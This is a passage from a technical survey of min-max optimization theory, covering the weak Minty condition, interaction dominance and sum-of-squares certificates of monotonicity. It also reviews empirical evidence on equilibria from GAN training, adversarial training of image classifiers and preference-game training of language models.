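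Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the condition only needs to hold within the ball of radius 2R around z\*, because their algorithm's iterates never leave it.

### How much violation the methods tolerate

Papers on this condition define ρ differently, so their limits are not directly comparable. The table converts three of these limits to the form used above. *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* (Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright, 2024) gives the widest limit. All three methods need on the order of 1/ε² queries, with an extra logarithmic factor in the last case.

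| Work | Lower bound on F(z)·(z − z\*) as written | Limit as written | Limit on ρ as used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖² | ρ < 1/(4L) | 1/(8L) |
| Pethick and colleagues | ρ‖F(z)‖² | ρ > −1/(2L) | 1/(2L) |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues | −ρ‖F(z)‖² | ρ < 1/L | 1/L |

Pethick and colleagues also extended the method to constrained players and proved that their analysis is tight. For γ = 1/L and any fixed η ≥ 1/L − 2ρ, the method fails to converge for some game that satisfies the weak Minty condition.

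Going beyond 1/(2L) therefore takes a different method. Alacaoglu and colleagues use implicit steps, which take the gradient at the end point u, as Wang and Chizat's particle method does:

u = z − γF(u).

This gradient matches the displacement from z exactly, so the factor of ½ in the earlier calculation disappears:

F(u)·(z − z\*) ≥ (γ − ρ)‖F(u)‖².

Moving from z all the way to u is safe only if ρ ≤ γ/2, the range earlier analyses covered. Moving a fraction 1 − ρ/γ of the way works for every ρ below γ. Finding u means solving a game whose objective is f plus quadratic terms that penalize each player for moving away from z. For γ < 1/L this game is strongly convex-strongly concave, so a standard solver needs logarithmically many queries. The method therefore requires ρ < γ < 1/L.

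A stronger condition buys a faster rate. The field is cohypomonotone if

(F(z) − F(w))·(z − w) ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(w)‖² for all z and w,

instead of only for w = z\*. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) introduced the first accelerated method for this setting, which needs order 1/ε queries. Alacaoglu and colleagues reach the same rate, up to a logarithm, for all ρ < 1/L by pulling every iterate slightly back towards the starting point. No first-order method can improve on order 1/ε even when the field is monotone.

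In monotone games, algorithms usually average out gradient noise by shrinking both step sizes to zero, but the inequality above needs γ > 2ρ. *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size* (Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps γ fixed and shrinks only η. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) instead uses increasingly large batches and raises the limit for one method of this type from 3/(8L) to 1/(2L). *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the noise has bounded variance.

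Smoothness is another restrictive assumption. *Extragradient Method for $(L_0, L_1)$-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) lets the Lipschitz constant of F grow with the size of F, at rate L₁. In exchange, the limit on ρ shrinks by a factor of 1 + L₁R·exp(L₁R), which is 3.7 for L₁R = 1 and 61 for L₁R = 3. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for runs that start close to a solution.

### When coupling outweighs curvature

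The weak Minty condition gives little idea of which games satisfy it. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, found a condition that can be read off the second derivatives. If x and y are single numbers, a game is α-interaction dominant when

f_xx + f_xy²/(1/γ − f_yy) ≥ α and −f_yy + f_xy²/(1/γ + f_xx) ≥ α,

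where subscripts denote second derivatives and γ is small enough to make both denominators positive. With several variables, matrices replace these numbers.

The term f_xx is the curvature in x when y stays fixed, and the fraction is the curvature that the y-player's reply adds. If the x-player moves in either direction, the y-player can reply in a way that increases f, at a rate that depends on the coupling f_xy. A strong enough coupling can therefore make the total curvature positive even where f_xx is negative.

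To make this precise, Grimmer and colleagues study the saddle envelope,

min_u max_v [f(u, v) + ‖u − x‖²/(2γ) − ‖v − y‖²/(2γ)].

The envelope has the same stationary pairs as f, and an implicit step on f is a GDA step on the envelope. If α > 0, the envelope is strongly convex-strongly concave even when f is neither convex nor concave. The game then has exactly one stationary pair, and implicit steps converge to it linearly if each is shortened to a suitable fraction of its full length. Alacaoglu and colleagues note that α ≥ 0 is equivalent to cohypomonotonicity with ρ = γ. *On the Linear Convergence of Extra-Gradient Methods for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2022) studies extragradient under the same condition.

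If only the y-player's inequality holds with a positive α, the envelope is strongly concave in y but may be nonconvex in x. Running Lin and colleagues' GDA on the envelope, with a smaller step size for x than for y, then finds a stationary pair within O(1/ε²) implicit steps if y stays bounded.

Weak coupling also allows convergence, at least locally. The players' problems are then almost separate, so Grimmer and colleagues start x at a local minimum of its own problem and y at a local maximum of its own, and prove convergence to a nearby stationary pair. Convergence can fail at intermediate coupling. Their example is a game with a separate polynomial for each player and a coupling term Axy. For small A, the implicit steps converge to one of four stationary pairs, depending on the start. For larger A, they fall into a cycle from every plotted start, and for still larger A they converge to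 a single stationary pair.

### Converging to each player's worst point

Grimmer and colleagues and Pethick and colleagues both test the limits of their theorems on the game

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + bxy + (a/2)y², with a, b > 0.

Here f is concave in x and convex in y, so both curvatures have the wrong sign. The field is F(z) = (−ax + by, −bx − ay), and

F(z)·z = −a‖z‖²,  ‖F(z)‖² = (a² + b²)‖z‖².

The weak Minty condition therefore holds at the origin with ρ = a/(a² + b²), and no smaller ρ will do. Since L = √(a² + b²), the product ρL is a/√(a² + b²). Each limit on ρL becomes a requirement on the coupling:

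- Diakonikolas and colleagues' theorem needs b > 7.9a.
- Pethick and colleagues' theorem needs b > 1.73a.
- Alacaoglu and colleagues' theorem covers every b > 0.

Interaction dominance gives α = −a + b²/(1/γ − a), which is positive when γ lies between ρ and 1/a. For example, γ = 1/(2a) requires b > a. If γ ≤ ρ, implicit steps diverge no matter how small a fraction of each step the players take.

For a = 1 and b = 2, L ≈ 2.24 and ρ = 0.2. GDA diverges at every step size, and so does the original extragradient method with equal steps. With γ = 1/L, the look-ahead method converges only for η below 0.047. At half that value, the squared distance from the origin shrinks by 0.8 per cent per round. With implicit steps and γ = ⅓, moving 40 per cent of the way to u shrinks the squared distance by 10 per cent per step, but moving all the way increases it by 12.5 per cent.

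The mechanism is visible in the look-ahead gradient, for which

F(z̄)·z = [γ(b² − a²) − a]‖z‖².

The players' own curvature pushes them outwards at rate a. The coupling makes them circle, as they do when the objective is xy, and looking ahead turns the circling into an inward pull that grows with b. For large b, this pull is stronger than the outward push.

But the origin is not an equilibrium. With y = 0, the x-player's cost is −(a/2)x², which is highest at x = 0, so any move lowers it. With x = 0, the y-player's payoff is (a/2)y², which is lowest at y = 0, so any move raises it. The methods converge to the origin from every starting point, even though each player's choice there is the worst response to the other's. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not guarantee that z\* is even a local equilibrium.

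On the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], with a = 1 and b = 2, the origin is the cautious choice for both players. The value function Φ(x) = ½ + 2|x| − ½x² is lowest at x = 0, so a cautious x-player who must move first would choose that point. By symmetry, the dual function is highest at y = 0. The duality gap at the origin is 1, the smallest on the square. No pure equilibrium exists, but if each player tosses a fair coin to choose between −1 and 1, neither can gain by deviating, and the x-player's guaranteed expected loss falls from ½ to 0.

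In other games the condition leads to a real equilibrium. Pethick and colleagues constructed the example

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(t) = 2t⁶/21 − t⁴/3 + t²/3,

where both players choose numbers between −4/3 and 4/3. This f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, but the origin is a global equilibrium and satisfies the weak Minty condition with ρ ≈ 0.120, below the limit 1/(2L) ≈ 0.165. They also tested a similar game, from Ya-Ping Hsieh and colleagues, in which ρ is at least 0.478 and the limit only about 0.04. Most versions of extragradient ended in a cycle. A version that adapts γ to the local curvature, and so often looks further ahead, reached the stationary pair in the simulations, although no theorem guarantees that it will.

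A natural example also comes from reinforcement learning, where Diakonikolas and colleagues found a Markov game with one state that satisfies the weak Minty condition but neither the Minty condition nor cohypomonotonicity. However, Alacaoglu and colleagues write that nobody has shown either weak Minty or cohypomonotonicity to hold for GANs and adversarial training.

### Certifying monotonicity with sums of squares

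Checking such a condition means verifying an inequality at infinitely many points. For games with polynomial payoffs, *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to check monotonicity, and the weaker property that each player's maximisation problem is concave. It also proves that deciding whether a game has either property is NP-hard, even for payoffs of degree 3.

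Let S(z) be the symmetric part of the Jacobian of F. The field is monotone if vᵀS(z)v ≥ 0 for every allowed z and every vector v of length 1. This expression is a polynomial in z and v. If it equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it cannot be negative. For f(x, y) = x⁴ + xy − y⁴, for example,

vᵀS(z)v = 12x²v₁² + 12y²v₂²,

which is visibly a sum of squares. In general, the certificate may also include sums of squares multiplied by the polynomials that define the strategy sets, since these are nonnegative at every allowed point.

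For a fixed maximum degree, searching for a certificate is a semidefinite program, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. If the search fails, the user can raise the degree and try again. Leon and colleagues proved that this succeeds at some finite degree for all monotone games except a set with zero volume in the space of coefficients. However, the required degree may be large, and a game may be monotone even if the search fails at a given degree.

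A related program finds the closest game with a certificate of monotonicity. Leon and colleagues applied it to a zero-sum game in which one player forgets an earlier move and no equilibrium exists. The payoff contains the term 10x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are choices by the same player, and a game of this form is monotone only if that term's coefficient is zero. The nearest certified game is therefore substantially different from the original, because the largest change to any coefficient is 10.

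On a laptop, the programs took about 0.05 seconds for a four-variable game of degree 4 and 38 seconds for one of degree 8. Leon and colleagues give a practical limit of roughly a dozen variables for polynomials of degree 4 or 6, which is too few for neural networks.

These certificates do not cover the weak Minty condition. In the quadratic game above, vᵀS(z)v = −a for every unit vector v, so no certificate of monotonicity can exist however strong the coupling is. For a known z\* and a fixed ρ, the weak Minty condition is also a polynomial inequality,

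F(z)·(z − z\*) + ρ‖F(z)‖² ≥ 0,

and the same kind of search could in principle certify it. But this requires knowing z\*, the pair that the algorithm is supposed to find.

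## What trained networks show

Nobody can check the weak Minty condition, or most of the others, for every setting of a large network's weights. But a single trained pair can sometimes show that a condition fails. For example, if a pair is stationary and one player could still gain by deviating, the game violates the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition for that player. Most of the experiments below on GANs and adversarial training date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are small by current standards. More recent work includes measurements of duality gaps in small preference games, which serve as models of language-model training.

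### Some GANs have no pure equilibrium

If the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, a GAN has a pure equilibrium, because no discriminator then does better than one that gives every sample the same score, and all generators do equally well against that discriminator. In practice, designers restrict the generator, for instance by limiting the size of its weight matrices, which prevents it from matching the training data exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that such a restriction can remove the equilibrium even when the data are normally distributed and the generator is linear.

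One of their examples is a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator's score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Suppose the real samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and |w| ≤ 1. The generator's samples have a standard deviation of at most 1, so it can get no closer to the data than w = 1, u = 0. The discriminator's best reply is then to give each sample s the score |s|, because values far from 0 are more common in the real data. The difference between the mean scores of real and generated samples is f = 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

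If the discriminator keeps that score, the generator can lower f by shifting all its samples away from 0. With u = 3, their mean size is 3.0 and f falls to −1.4. But the shift makes the generator worse, since Φ rises from 0.8 to 3.0. The game has no pure equilibrium, because x would have to minimise Φ and y would have to be a best reply. Only one pair meets both conditions, up to a constant added to the score, and the generator can lower f by moving away from it.

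Randomising solves this particular game. If the generator draws u from a normal distribution with variance 3, its outputs have variance 1 + 3 = 4, matching the data. This strategy and a constant score form a mixed equilibrium with value 0.

Farnia and Ozdaglar proved similar results for the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator and for a Wasserstein GAN based on squared distances. If the discriminator is quadratic, the Wasserstein game doesn't have even a local equilibrium. An equilibrium can still exist when the generator is restricted. If the data have standard deviation ½ and the generator must have |w| ≥ 1, the best reply in the first example becomes −|s|. The generator then does best by placing its samples as close to 0 as possible, which w = 1, u = 0 already achieves.

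### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether real training ends at an equilibrium by training three kinds of GAN on MNIST handwritten digits and CelebA celebrity portraits. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. This could not have lowered the objective if the networks had been at a local equilibrium, but the objective fell rapidly in all six experiments. The generated pictures lost their quality completely, much as the samples drift away from the data in the example with u = 3.

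The experiments show that these runs did not stop at a local equilibrium, but they cannot show that none exists. The fall in the objective is also a lower bound on f(x, y) − h(y), the most the x-player could gain. Dividing half the squared gradient norm at the start by this fall would give an upper bound on the PL constant μ_x without knowing h(y).

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, the conference version of the same paper, then repeated the test with a discriminator that could partly respond. They replaced f by

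f_λ(x, y) = max_{y′} [f(x, y′) − λ‖D_{y′} − D_y‖²],

where the norm compares how steeply the two discriminators' scores change at the data points. With λ = 0 this is Φ(x), and as λ grows it approaches f(x, y). An equilibrium of f_λ is called a proximal equilibrium. With λ = 0.1, and 50 optimiser steps to approximate each reply, further training of the generator barely changed the objective and the pictures stayed good. This fits a game in which the generator moves first and should care about Φ, even if its loss against one fixed discriminator can still fall.

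Training on f_λ from the start also raised the Inception score, which rates generated images by how clearly a classifier recognises them and how varied they are. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the score rose from 5.62 to 6.12 for the best network and from 2.52 to 4.23 for the worst. However, the new method took 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with 5 in ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra steps. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) uses proximal equilibria to measure how far a GAN has converged.

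### Curvature and rotation at the end of training

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined the end points of training more directly. They trained one GAN with the generator loss that gives stronger early gradients and a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on the discriminator's slope. The data were a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR10. At the best point of each run they checked that the gradients were small, and then computed the largest eigenvalues of two kinds of matrix:

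- The Jacobian of the joint field describes how both players move near the point. If all its eigenvalues have positive real parts, nearby pairs move towards the point under small steps. Imaginary parts mean that the players circle it.
- The Hessian of a player's own loss describes its curvature while the opponent stays fixed. A negative eigenvalue means that the player could lower its loss by moving.

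Most end points were stable. A few had an eigenvalue with a negative real part, but they performed about as well as the stable ones. In every case, the generator's Hessian had a negative eigenvalue, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss instead of a minimum. For the first kind of GAN on CIFAR10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

A point can be stable for the pair and still be a bad choice for one player alone. Jin and colleagues' example of a local minimax point, the origin of −x² + 5xy − y², shows how. With y held at 0, x is at its worst nearby choice. If y moves twice as fast as x, the matrix for the joint movement is

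[−2, 5; −10, 4], with eigenvalues 1 ± 6.4i.

The real part, 1, pulls the players toward the point, and the imaginary part makes them circle it several times on the way. If both players move at the same speed, the real part is 0 and they circle the point without getting closer. Berard and colleagues also used different step sizes for the two players. They compare the motion near such a point to that of a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays near the centre if the saddle turns fast enough.

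Rotation at points other than the end point can be detected from the angle between the joint field and the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones, measured along that line. If the players were simply attracted to the end point, the cosine of this angle would change sign there. If they only circled it, the cosine would be near 0 along most of the line, with a bump at the end point. All the GANs tested showed a bump, and on MNIST and CIFAR10 the cosine also changed sign. The Jacobians had large imaginary eigenvalues too, so the circling seen in toy games such as xy also occurs in image generation.

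These measurements are hard to reconcile with two-sided PL, under which every stationary pair is an equilibrium. The gradients were small but not zero, so a tiny PL constant remains possible. If the gradient has norm 0.01 and the loss curves downwards at rate 1 in some direction over a distance of 0.1, the generator can lower its loss by at least about 0.005, so μ_x can be at most ½(0.01)²/0.005 = 0.01. The CIFAR10 run in which the discriminator was also at a saddle point is evidence against concavity in y and PL for the y-player. Neither finding contradicts the weak Minty condition, which allows a stationary pair where both players' curvatures have the wrong sign.

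### Training against past opponents

Grnarova and colleagues' theorem for semi-concave games covers discriminators with one layer. To train deep GANs, Grnarova and colleagues kept the idea of playing against the opponent's history but changed almost everything else:

- Each player takes gradient steps on its average loss against past opponents, instead of calling an oracle for the global minimum.
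- The discriminator uses its actual past payoffs, because linear approximations are justified only for a concave payoff. Both players also have a penalty on the size of their weights, which shrinks over time.
- Each player faces a queue of K past opponents instead of all of them. At intervals, the current network replaces the oldest one in the queue. The intervals grow during training, since the networks change less as they improve.
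- The final output is the newest generator alone, not a mixture over all rounds.

In one test, every image combined three random digits, for 1,000 possible combinations. The researchers generated 25,600 images from each model and used a classifier to count how many combinations appeared. In another test, they searched for the noise input that brought the generator's output closest to a given CIFAR10 photograph and recorded the remaining squared error.

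| Past opponents stored | Digit combinations covered, of 1,000 | Error on unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GAN) | 629 ± 121 | 59.5 ± 3.7 |
| 5 | 743 ± 64 | 56.7 ± 3.6 |
| 10 | 795 ± 37 | 53.8 ± 3.5 |
| 25 | not reported | 46.8 ± 3.0 |

The digit results are averages over ten runs. If the ranges are standard deviations, the improvement from 629 to 795 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The CelebA results are much less certain. The number of test portraits that seemed to be missing from the generator's range fell from 2,568 to 1,007 out of 50,000, but the standard GAN's figure varied by ± 4,148. The extra variety also requires more computation, which grows in proportion to K.

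The experiments support the idea that training a generator against a history of opponents makes its output more varied. They do not test the theorem, since the discriminators were deep, there was no oracle, and nobody measured the duality gap of a mixture. The theorem also could not explain the result, because exact minimisation makes a flexible generator collapse to one point, so the newest generator in the theoretical algorithm might cover only one of the 1,000 combinations. The practical version covers 795 partly because its gradient steps stop far short of the global minimum.

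Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2020), in *GANs with First-Order Greedy Discriminators*, developed a method whose theory does allow deep networks on both sides. It builds on Mangoubi and Vishnoi's idea of an opponent who can only climb, but uses gradients without second derivatives. Each round works as follows:

1. Propose a random change to the generator, such as a noisy gradient step.
2. Let the discriminator climb from its current weights until its gradient is small.
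3. Keep both changes if the resulting loss is sufficiently lower than before. If it is not, usually reject them, and do so more often as training goes on.

The method stops when it rejects a fixed number of proposed generator changes in a row. Keswani and colleagues proved that, for any bounded, smooth f, it reaches a point where a proposed change is unlikely to help the generator once the discriminator has been updated by gradient ascent. The number of gradient evaluations is polynomial in the smoothness constants and the accuracy. The hardness results do not cover this weaker kind of solution.

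Keswani and colleagues' method consistently found more of the components of a Gaussian mixture than GDA did. On CIFAR10, its Inception scores varied less from run to run than those of GDA, which sometimes produced poor images.

### Attacks on image classifiers

For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues attack an image by keeping the classifier's weights x fixed, starting from a random perturbation y and repeating

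y ← P_S(y + α sign ∇_y f(x, y)),

where P_S moves the perturbation back into the allowed set and the sign makes every pixel change by the same amount. They ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR10. The final losses for each image were closely clustered, with no outliers.

The perturbations themselves were about as far apart as two random points of the allowed set. On the line between two of them, the loss curved upwards and was lower in the middle than at the ends. A concave function cannot have this shape, so the semi-concave theorem does not apply. The evidence suggests a looser version of gradient dominance, in which local maxima may differ but all have nearly the highest loss.

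The classifier could still move in the wrong direction, because two replies with similar losses can have very different gradients in x. In the game y(x² − 1), for example, the replies y = 1 and y = −1 have similar losses near x = 1 but opposite gradients. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images nevertheless fell steadily during training. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained against the attack learned only to give the same answer for every image, although they learned to classify well with ordinary training.

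Any attack gives only a lower bound on Φ(x), since a better one may exist, so the share of images a classifier gets right under attack is an upper bound on its true robustness. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier, this share fell from 93.2 per cent under an attack with 40 steps and one start to 89.3 per cent with 100 steps and 20 starts, which means the number of errors rose by more than half. Their CIFAR10 classifier, trained against 7-step attacks, got 50.0 per cent right under those attacks but only 45.8 per cent under 20-step attacks.

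Later evidence is mixed. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 reduced its defence's accuracy only marginally and that repeated restarts made little difference. But this shows only that one attack has stopped improving. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against classifiers trained to be robust.

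*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared attacks that use fixed step sizes with one that adapts its step size. On Mądry and colleagues' classifiers, among others, the adaptive attack left fewer images correctly classified at every iteration budget. For some other defences, a combination of different attacks found many more errors than any version of the standard attack. Similar losses across runs of one attack are therefore weak evidence that it has found the global maximum, since every run can miss the same higher-loss perturbations.

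### Language models that compete for preference

Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual method assigns each answer a single score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Such a score cannot represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One alternative is to treat training as a game. Let u and v be the two players' distributions over answers to a prompt, and let

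ℓ(u, v) = the probability that people prefer an answer drawn from v to one drawn from u.

This is a matrix game, and its value is ½ because the players are interchangeable. A model that plays the equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent. The game is bilinear in u and v but not in the weights of the networks that produce them, so it is a hidden convex-concave game.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply the look-ahead idea to this game. Since the players are interchangeable, one model can play both sides. It gives answer i a score θ_i and chooses that answer with probability proportional to exp(θ_i). Let p_i(θ) be the probability that answer i beats an answer from the model with scores θ. The trial step and the real step are

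θ′ = θ + η[p(θ) − β(θ − θ_ref)],  θ⁺ = θ + η[p(θ′) − β(θ − θ_ref)].

The term with β pulls the model towards a reference model θ_ref, which makes the game strongly convex-strongly concave in the distributions. Without that term and the trial step, the update would be Freund and Schapire's multiplicative rule. With exact probabilities, the current model converges linearly to the equilibrium of the game with the β term, so there is no need for averaging, which would require storing and running many past language models.

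For n possible answers, the theorem requires a step size η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1). With ten answers and β = 0.01, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of 2.7 about every 2,100 steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 pieces each, so the permitted step size would be far too small to use. The theorem also assumes a separate score for every answer, whereas a network computes all the scores from shared weights.

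Zhou and colleagues measured the duality gap in games with ten answers and random preferences. With exact updates, the gap fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts, until it reached one millionth, the limit of their numerical precision. They then trained Gemma models with two billion parameters, using another Gemma model as the judge, and measured win rates instead of duality gaps. The two best versions trained with their method beat the reference model in about 77 per cent of comparisons. They also beat two versions trained with another method, Nash-MD, in 53 to 56 per cent of comparisons.

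Win rates give a lower bound on the duality gap. If some opponent beats a model with probability q, the model's gap in the game without the pull is at least 2q − 1. One model trained with a simpler method lost 57.9 per cent of its comparisons with an EGPO model, so its gap is at least 0.158. No rival in the table beat EGPO more than half the time, so the lower bound for EGPO is zero. Finding out whether its gap is small would require training a new opponent specifically to beat it, much as a stronger attack tests an image classifier.

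Zhou and colleagues also report that the judge's preferences were not transitive. Models trained with a method called MPO won 70 to 72 per cent of comparisons with the reference model, slightly less than Nash-MD's 73 per cent, but won 51 to 54 per cent of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. These results still rank MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference model third, so they do not form a cycle. Averaging over many answers can also produce this pattern even when each answer has a consistent score. The result is therefore only weak evidence that preference training needs an equilibrium.

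Other recent papers also address the gap between distributions and weights. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses models with parameters and proves that plain self-play converges with high probability. The analysis also suggests that self-play may be unstable, so the paper adds a proximal term and applies the modified method to language models. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) studies a game in which one player learns to imitate example answers and the other learns a reward that separates its answers from the examples. It bounds the duality gap by the sum of the players' average regrets, as in convex-concave games, but the bound applies to averages over all rounds.

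For hidden games in general, much depends on whether the Jacobian from weights to outputs keeps its rank. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that it does for very wide two-layer networks, but they cite evidence that in practical architectures it can lose rank, or nearly lose it, during training. Based on their proof, one could test narrower networks by checking whether the Jacobian's smallest singular value stays above half its initial value.

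*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the model's weights fixed. For each prompt, it samples N answers, estimates the preference between each pair, and solves the resulting matrix game by linear programming or by self-play with simple updates. With 32 answers, this takes 496 comparisons per prompt. The game is small and bilinear, so the classical theory applies in full, but an equilibrium among 32 answers may still lose to an answer the model did not sample.
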